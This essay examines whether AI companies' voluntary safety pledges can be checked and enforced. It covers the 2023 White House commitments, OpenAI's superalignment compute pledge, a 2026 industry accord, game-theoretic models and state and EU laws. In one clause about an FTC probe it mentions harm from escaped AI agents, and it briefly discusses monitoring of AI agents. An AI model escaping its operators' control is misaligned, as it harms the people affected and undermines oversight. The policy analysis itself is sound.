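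If one company promises to monitor all its AI agents and does so, a rival can publish the same promise and monitor only a tenth of its own. This also hurts the careful company. Suppose a company gains 80 units in customers, recruits and goodwill if the public knows it is careful, and nothing if the public knows it is careless. Being careful costs 30. If all companies publish the same pledge but only half are careful, the public can't tell them apart and credits each with the average, 40. Careful companies are left with 10 and careless ones with 40, so some careful companies cut back. Once only a quarter are careful, the credit falls to 20 and each careful company ends up with a loss of 10. If the public could reliably check the pledges, careful companies would keep 50 and careless ones would get nothing.

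Economists call this adverse selection. It also happens in the used car market, where buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one offer an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling.

A careful company can't always disclose enough for outsiders to check its pledges. A full description of how it protects its model weights, for example, would help thieves. A report of no incidents is also weak evidence, since the company may have good safeguards or may be bad at noticing incidents.

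### From public documents to private decisions

Pledges differ in how much an outsider would have to see to check them:

| The company promises to ... | To check this, an outsider needs ... | A company can keep up appearances by ... |
|---|---|---|
| publish a document | the document | writing a vague one |
| achieve a test result | access to the model and enough time to test it properly | choosing an easy test or stopping early |
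| spend a share of its computing power on safety | usage records, the company's total and a definition of safety work | relabelling ordinary work as safety work |
| make a certain decision, such as stopping if a model is too dangerous | knowledge of what its managers knew and discussed | judging that the model is not dangerous enough |

Anyone could see which companies had missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework. Test results are harder to judge, because an attacker with two months might get weapons instructions from a model even if a tester tried for two days and failed. Outsiders also can't test a model that a company uses only internally unless the company gives them access.

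Pledges about decisions are the hardest to check, because if a company doesn't stop when it should, it carries on as before. A company can make such a pledge easier to check by promising to publish its test results and its reasons before each release. Outsiders can then see whether it published them, even if they disagree with its judgement.

A third of the frameworks METR counted had no condition for halting development. If companies made pledges only for show, promises about private decisions, such as when to halt development, would probably be the most popular, because they are the easiest to break unnoticed. Some companies evidently expected that a promise to halt would restrict them, perhaps because their own staff would know if they broke it.

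### What sixteen companies could show

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is the broadest attempt to check AI companies' pledges. Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 White House commitments by July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and gave every company a 1 or a 0 on each. For the commitment on risks to society, for example, they separately scored whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

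A company scored 1 on an indicator if documents it had published by December 31, 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers read blog posts, technical reports, product policies and safety frameworks, and used an AI search tool to find more. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analyses, so that each company controlled its own score through what it chose to publish.

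OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple scored lowest, with 13 percent, equivalent to four. The average was 53 percent.

Six of the seven companies that signed in July 2023 had the six highest scores, all at least 60 percent. The other ten companies therefore averaged at most about 47 percent. Eight of those ten signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. Signing early may not explain the higher scores, though. The top six were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most capable models, so they probably had more safety staff and more to write about.

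For six of the eight commitments, at least one company got full marks. The security of model weights was by far the weakest area, with an average score of 17 percent and 11 companies scoring zero. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) earned about 8 of the 15 points available to them.

That result could reflect poor security or security measures that companies kept secret. The scoring gives no credit for undisclosed work, yet only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish what they did. A company could have kept the other seven and scored zero on all of them. Wang and colleagues accept that companies may have security reasons for saying little about their weights, and may not be free to reveal what they have shared with governments. They also note that some signatories mostly don't build models, so a commitment to protect weights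 hardly applies to them. They still think companies could disclose more without harming their security or profits.

The scores can also be too high because the evidence comes from the companies themselves. A company that describes a practice it doesn't follow still gets the point. OpenAI's 83 percent is therefore better evidence that it documents its practices well than that it follows them.

Even someone with full access to a company might not be able to tell whether it had kept its promises. The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than any released at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company that never built such a model had promised nothing about its actual products. For the September signatories, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best. The researchers recommend that future commitments state what evidence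 would show they had been kept, and suggest that companies report six months later on what they did. The report could also explain what they would have done without the commitment.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

A pledge with a number in it sounds easier to check. In July 2023 OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date" (compute means computing power) to a new "Superalignment" team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

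The team lasted less than a year. Both leaders left in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike wrote on X that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that its share of computing power had never come close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. That summer, after a group of US senators asked about the pledge, Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company.

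Altman's version differed from the original pledge in how much computing power it promised and what that power could be used for. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023 and 400,000 a year later. The original pledge would cover a fifth of the first figure, or 20,000 chips, which is only 5 percent of the later total. If the company meant to spread that amount over four years, the team would get the equivalent of 5,000 chips in an average year. Altman's version would cover a fifth of the later total, or 80,000 chips, but these could also go to work such as filtering harmful answers, which OpenAI needs to sell its products.

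To check whether OpenAI had kept its pledge, outsiders would have needed to know the company's total computing power, how much of it the team had used, and what the company counted as safety work. Former employees could describe what the team had asked for and failed to get, but they didn't necessarily know how their leaders were counting. Judging by the reports, OpenAI probably broke the pledge as its own researchers understood it. But the pledge's four years don't end until July 2027, so the company could have replied that it meant to provide most of the computing power later.

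### The White House accord

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which six companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, deals directly with checking. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced it to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. According to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), Zuckerberg discussed AI regulation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner. He then spoke to Nvidia's Jensen Huang about principles the major companies could agree on, and sent the other executives a draft.

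The result fits on one page. It describes four layers of "controls and audits", which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length:

| Layer | Its task | What each company decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to stop them from hacking | Which controls are "robust" enough |
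| An internal team | To ensure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | The team's size and powers |
| An external auditor or evaluator | To assess whether the controls are "operating as intended" | Who the auditor is and what it may see |
| An independent committee of the board | To receive reports from the other three and ensure that problems are fixed | How much the public learns |

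A monitoring system can operate "as intended" and still be inadequate. If a company designs its system to examine 1 percent of what its AI agents do, an auditor who confirms this can report that the system operates as intended, even if 1 percent is far too little. The auditor's report then goes to the company's own board committee. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, makes the broader criticism in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) that companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight.

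Critics have also attacked the accord's wording. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* was written by a former negotiator of company agreements for CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord's signatories, however, wrote that they "believe" each company "should" have the four layers. The former negotiator would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement because nobody can disprove them. According to the article, the companies use "will" only at the end, where they promise to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices.

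This criticism goes slightly too far, because the companies also wrote near the end that each of them is "committed to doing this". Stronger verbs would not have helped much. Even if a company says it "shall" have robust controls, it is hard to show that it broke its pledge when nobody has defined "robust". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the signatories named no auditors, set no technical standard for audits, and provided for no penalties or supervising agency. In September, they also set no dates.

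Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Such policing would be a form of peer review, but none of the four layers lets a company inspect a rival. The signatories will learn what the others choose to tell them at their regular meetings.

### Promising less together than alone

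Some of the same people had asked for more seventeen days before the signing, when Amodei called on companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models and Altman and Musk agreed, as NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026) reports. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, pointed out that the accord did not mention pacing, according to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*.

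The accord is also weaker on outside scrutiny. It does not specify how much evaluators may see, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised them employee-like access. For signatories that had made no such promise, the accord may have been an improvement.

The most likely reason is that a joint text needs every signature, so the least willing company has the most influence over what it contains. Zuckerberg called the accord a start and something "that the whole industry could come to". In the experiments on a common minimum, the lowest proposal also applied to everyone, and contributions rose. But all the players could count the units in that minimum, whereas companies have no similar way to measure "robust internal controls".

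Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign even this text, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments.

The signatories' own stronger promises remained in force after they signed the accord. The danger is that a company will later judge itself by the accord's easier standard, as OpenAI seems to have done when it linked its outside assessments to the accord.

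### The case for a loose agreement

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defends the accord's flexibility. It argues that rules written in advance tend to be too prescriptive and can harm innovation. Auditors who examine a company's procedures, it says, may find flaws before anyone is hurt. It also welcomes the freedom to choose an auditor without a government licence. If something goes wrong, the audit record could help courts distinguish a reckless company from one that had an unforeseen accident. National Law Review adds that companies know things about their systems that regulators may not, and that detailed technical rules could quickly become obsolete.

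These are good reasons not to specify the technical content of safeguards in a one-page agreement, but weaker reasons to leave out who audits, how much auditors may see and what they may publish, because those terms don't go out of date when models improve. Letting companies choose their auditors also gives an auditor who hopes to keep the contract a reason to be lenient, and outsiders who can't see the evidence can't tell whether the audit was lenient.

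The Cato Institute itself doubts that the arrangement will last. New companies may reach the frontier without having signed, and smaller ones had no say in standards that may eventually govern them. The institute also asks who would decide whether a company's controls are robust, and whether a positive audit would protect a company from government action.

To its credit, the accord changed the Trump administration's position. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that officials had been wary of outside evaluators because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development. After September 29, a company that let auditors in could say that the president had endorsed independent audits.

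Amodei was cautious on the day, saying that the technology has very real risks and that how to address them was "still under discussion", according to WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

### The deadlines set in December

The accord became easier to check two months later. On October 4 Trump had announced a task force of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force, which must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That makes the report due at the start of February 2027. On December 3 the task force met the signatories and agreed on dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) set out:

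| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company says it has one |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's identity, if either side discloses it |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls | The plan itself |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Nothing, unless the company publishes the standards |
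| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | Whether the company says the committee met |

From January 1, a reporter can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is. A company without an answer will look bad next to rivals that have one, and that might push a slow company to act. The later steps are harder for outsiders to see, and the wording "aim to" means that a company whose committee never meets may not have broken its word. Stan notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish.

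### Commitments with a penalty

Voluntary commitments can work much better if breaking them carries a penalty. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies this with a model in which two companies race through about 100 steps of development. A company that takes precautions pays a small cost and advances one step per round, while a company that skips them pays nothing and advances faster, by 1.5 steps in the main example. The first to finish wins a large prize, which the two share if they tie. But a company that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

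With the paper's settings and a 50 percent chance of disaster, the average payoffs per round are:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company is safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Company is unsafe | 76.2 | 38.5 |

In Han and colleagues' model, when the chance of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent, each company does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if both were safe. Above that range, companies tend to choose safety anyway. Below it, both gain by taking the risk, so a regulator that punished every risk would leave them worse off, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. The model leaves out harm to anyone else, because a disaster destroys only the gains of the company that took the risk. For a technology that could harm millions of people, the range in which recklessness is acceptable would be much smaller or would disappear.

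One proposed solution lets each company choose, before the race, whether to commit to safety. The commitment applies only if both companies agree to it. If a company then skips precautions, its rival or an outside institution imposes a penalty that slows it down. Companies that don't commit can take risks without punishment.

Some of the simulated companies commit and keep their word, and some of those also punish a partner who cheats. Others make false commitments, take risks openly without committing, or act safely without committing. Companies tend to copy whichever strategy earns more, as in the model of media coverage. Han and colleagues found that commitments backed by penalties made development considerably safer than punishment alone did when individual and common interests conflicted. These commitments also left companies free to take risks when both would gain.

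Whether a penalty works depends on how much it slows the cheat and how much it slows the company that imposes it. In one setting, the penalty cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 steps per round to 0.5 and the honest company's from 1 to 0.7, and the honest company still wins if it acts early. In another, punishing stops the honest company completely, so the cheat overtakes it even at a reduced speed. An outside institution can impose the penalty without slowing the honest company.

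### What happens when breaches stay hidden

In Han and colleagues' model, the penalty follows an unsafe choice in an earlier round, so each company can see what the other did. Rivals in AI usually can't. The payoffs make it possible to work out roughly how much detection the scheme needs. Assume that a cheat who is caught loses the race and earns nothing, while one who is never caught collects the full unsafe payoff against a safe rival:

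| Chance of disaster | Payoff from keeping the commitment | Payoff from an unnoticed breach | Share of cheats that must be caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 51 | 99 | 49% |
| 50% | 51 | 76 | 33% |
| 65% | 51 | 53 | 4% |

This restates the earlier condition for keeping a pledge. Monitoring has to be best when the risk is moderate, because fear of disaster then deters cheating less. For the same reason, a company that underestimates the danger of its own model needs closer monitoring.

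If nobody can detect breaches, a commitment can be worse for a careful company than no commitment. At a 50 percent chance of disaster, a company that trusts a false promise and takes precautions earns 0.6 per round, compared with 38.5 if it had refused to commit and raced too. Companies fooled this way would learn to stay out of agreements, even with honest rivals.

Late detection can be almost as bad as no detection. Suppose the penalty cuts the cheat's speed to 0.5 steps per round and the honest company's to 0.7 for the rest of a 100-step race. If the honest company discovers the breach after 20 rounds, it still wins. If it takes 37 rounds, a little more than half the time the cheat would have needed to finish unpunished, the cheat wins because its lead is already too large. Outsiders first heard of the shortfall in OpenAI's computing pledge about ten months after the company made the pledge,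 when the team had already broken up.

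## Laws that hold companies to their published commitments

In Han and colleagues' model, an outside institution could punish a company for breaking its commitment without slowing the company that kept its own. Governments can do this. Three American states and the European Union now have rules relevant to AI companies' pledges.

A law can limit backsliding in two ways. It can require a practice that used to be voluntary, so that withdrawing the pledge doesn't remove the duty. Or it can penalise a company for breaking its own published policy. Suppose a company promises 30 days of testing for each model. If the law requires at least 20, the company can cut its testing to 20 days but no further. If the law only punishes broken promises, the company can rewrite its policy to promise 10 days and then test for only 10.

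### Three state laws

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) uses both methods. It took effect on January 1, 2026, and its main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, so none can now withdraw its framework altogether.

California's law largely lets a company decide what its framework says. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets danger thresholds, which safeguards follow, how it protects model weights and how it handles models that it uses only internally. But the company chooses the thresholds and safeguards, so it could set a high threshold, promise modest safeguards and comply by following them.

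The law also lets a company weaken its framework. After a material change, the company has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Anthropic's 2023 policy was stricter, because it required the company to publish a change before acting on it. But if a company today dropped a promise from its legally required framework, as Anthropic once dropped its promise to define level 4, it would have to justify the change publicly if the change was "material". The law does not define that term.

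New York at first went further. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) prohibited large developers from releasing a model if the release would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", such as 100 deaths or serious injuries from a weapon the model helped to create. This set a minimum safety standard, but a vague one, because a court would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable.

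The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced that ban with duties much like California's. It also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. New York still requires slightly more than California. Companies must describe their practices "in detail" and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours rather than California's 15 days, and a new state office can add reporting requirements.

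The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds an audit requirement. Large developers must publish and follow a framework from January 2028 and hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted versions of the published documents and must report any material deviations from the law's requirements, including the requirement that the company follow its own framework. The company then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions.

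This settles several questions that the White House accord left open, such as what an auditor may see and whether the public learns the result. But the auditor checks whether a company complied, not whether its framework is good enough, so a company that promises little can expect a clean report if it does what it promised.

| | Minimum level of safety? | May a company weaken its framework? | Enforcement |
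|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | Yes, with a published justification within 30 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No, since the amendment | Yes, on the same terms | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 (framework and audits from January 2028) | No, but an annual audit | Yes, on the same terms | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
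| EU code of practice | Partly: a "state-of-the-art" framework | Yes, if it remains state of the art | The European Commission can demand information or recall a model |

### Europe's moving standard

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to setting a minimum. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies' duties under the AI Act are binding. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may show in other ways that they meet those duties. The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026.

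The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* sets out what signatories promise. The most important term is the requirement that their framework be "state-of-the-art". If regulators judge frameworks against the best current practice, the standard will rise whenever the leading companies improve. A company would eventually have to update its 2025 framework, and the EU's AI Office could object to a weakening that California would allow.

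Signatories nevertheless set their own criteria for acceptable risk and decide whether a model meets them. The code also contains something like a competitor clause, which exempts a model from the chapter's security measures if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief gains little by stealing the weaker model, but it also means that one company can remove another's duty by releasing the weights of a more capable model.

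The code gives outsiders less to compare than the American laws do, because companies send their frameworks to the AI Office and publish summaries only "as necessary".

### What a breach costs

The American fines are tiny relative to a frontier company's revenue. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million of revenue in about eight minutes and $3 million in less than half an hour. A fine of that size would not deter a company from breaking a promise that costs tens of millions of dollars to keep.

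The laws probably do more by making breaches easier to detect, which can make even a burdensome pledge worth keeping. A company that breaks its own framework violates California law, and the state protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a violation to the attorney general. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report concerns anonymously within the company. With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of the other steps it took to follow its framework.

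These provisions help most with promises about private decisions, which outsiders can hardly check. An engineer who sees managers ignore a threshold can now report it to someone with the power to act. If a court then found that the company had broken its own safety policy, the damage to its reputation would probably hurt it more than the fine. But only the attorney general can sue a company for violating its framework, so enforcement depends largely on whether that office has the staff and the will to sue.

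### Deceptive claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, may be able to act on a broken pledge even where no AI law applies, because it has authority over unfair and deceptive business practices. Broadly, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. For example, a company would clearly be deceiving customers if it advertised a safety test it had never run.

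Promises about the future are harder to enforce. The FTC would have a good case if a company never meant to keep its pledge, or kept advertising it after abandoning it. It would have a weaker case against a company that made a pledge sincerely and later withdrew it publicly, as Anthropic says it did. The pledge must also matter to customers. A business may well choose a chatbot because the developer promises to protect its data, but few choose one because the developer promises to stop training a dangerous successor. The FTC can therefore probably enforce pledges about products more easily than pledges to pause training.

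Nonnecke (2023), in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, argued that the tests and reports promised in the 2023 commitments would produce documents the FTC could use as evidence. The Cato Institute similarly sees the 2026 accord as a public promise the FTC could enforce, but asks whether the government would wait for a court ruling or settlement before imposing sanctions. The accord's wording would make an FTC case difficult, since it is hard to prove that a company misstated what it believes it should do.

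The FTC has at least asked about safety claims before. In a 2023 investigation, it demanded that OpenAI hand over its public statements about the limitations and risks of its products, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

The FTC's current investigation is broader. On September 30, 2026, the agency confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). It had taken the first steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on security incidents and safeguards and for some marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic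 following safety failures*.

The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies claimed with what they did. But the FTC could also treat harm from escaped AI agents as an unfair practice, without having to show that a company broke a promise. When the investigation became public, the agency had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The subpoenas are the latest step it has confirmed.

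### Promising less once promises bind

Enforcement gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose a company usually tests its models for 30 days but expects to manage only 15 for one model in five. While nobody enforces its promises, it may promise 30 days and risk missing that target. Once a breach can bring a fine, its lawyers will probably advise it to promise 15 days, or merely "appropriate" testing. Its commitment would then be weaker, even if it tests as much as before.

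In Schmidt and Ockenfels' experiment, players who made individual commitments promised less when the computer enforced those commitments, but they gave more. In the Singapore experiment, fines did not improve conduct because players could pledge little or refuse to join. The state laws also let AI companies pledge little, but large companies can't opt out.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced some firm promises with public goals less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The change looks like an example of this caution, but Anthropic still describes the policy as voluntary and points to a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, as part of how it meets the new legal requirements. With this arrangement, a company can keep its most ambitious aims out of the document that the state enforces.

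Keeping the Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the framework California requires may not fully protect Anthropic. California defines a framework by its contents, so the attorney general could argue that the policy is one too. The state also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, wherever those statements appear, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

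The timing only weakly supports the idea that the law caused the retreat. Anthropic widened its exception for careless rivals in October 2024, and OpenAI announced its competitor clause in April 2025. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, so companies were loosening their pledges before any of these state laws could punish a breach. Anthropic also did not cite legal risk as a reason for the retreat, and it had campaigned for laws of this kind.

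Since then, frameworks have become longer and broader. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that five companies had published fuller versions as American and European deadlines approached. Google DeepMind, for example, had extended its framework to cover models that manipulate people, models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, and models used internally. But the institute also found that the new frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions.

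California requires the frameworks to cover internal use but not numerical thresholds. This is consistent with companies adding what the law required and little else. It doesn't show that enforcement made the frameworks vaguer, because many thresholds were vague from the beginning. Anthropic's first policy depended on whether a model would "substantially" increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, at a time when nobody could have fined the company for breaking it.

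The danger of vagueness is clearest at xAI. The institute found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release, so a violation of such a framework would be hard to prove. The first fine for violating a framework will be a better test of the side effect, because other companies will then see which wording led to the fine.

### Whether pledges prepare for law or delay it

The laws support the view that voluntary pledges make later legislation easier. California's legislature noted that the major developers had already made publishing a framework "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough. New York's amended act contains nearly the same finding. Legislators could require frameworks with little fear of demanding the impossible, because several companies had already written one. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*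 (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compared the safety measures in a draft of the EU code with what leading companies had already published.

Amodei wants to repeat the sequence. In November 2026 he outlined legislation that would cover risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and the pace of frontier development. He described Anthropic's recent measures as first steps towards following such a law voluntarily.

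Pledges may also achieve things that American law can't. Nonnecke cites a Maryland law that forced online platforms to publish information about political advertisements. A court struck it down because compelling the platforms to speak violated the First Amendment. She warns that a law forcing AI companies to open up their data and models could face the same objection, which a voluntary promise avoids.

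Critics think pledges mainly help companies delay binding rules. KSL reported in October 2026 that the United States was further from governing AI than a few years earlier. The White House had just announced a voluntary accord instead of new rules. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, called that approach "no substitute for hard law". Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the FTC, said self-regulation had consistently failed, even at getting companies to obey existing laws.

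President Trump has also signed an executive order aimed at blocking state regulation of AI, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress replaced the state laws with something like the accord, companies could no longer be legally required to follow their own frameworks.

Leading companies also influence the terms of these laws. Illinois legislators amended SB 315 to address concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of company secrets, according to Rewind 93.5. They also postponed the start from 2027 to 2028. Some of these changes probably improved the law, since an audit is of little use if anyone can carry it out. All three state laws also give leading companies a less obvious influence by requiring companies to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", which the leading companies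 largely decide.

The critics' case is stronger on the content of the laws than on their timing. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it (Goodwin, 2025). New York enacted a ban on unreasonable risks and then removed it. So existing pledges did not stop legislators from trying to set a minimum level of safety. But in both states, the duty that survived was one the leading companies had already accepted, and having that option may have made it easier to settle for less.

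States also imitate one another. New York lowered its requirements to roughly California's level, and Illinois then matched that level and added audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers of the most advanced models operate in all three states.
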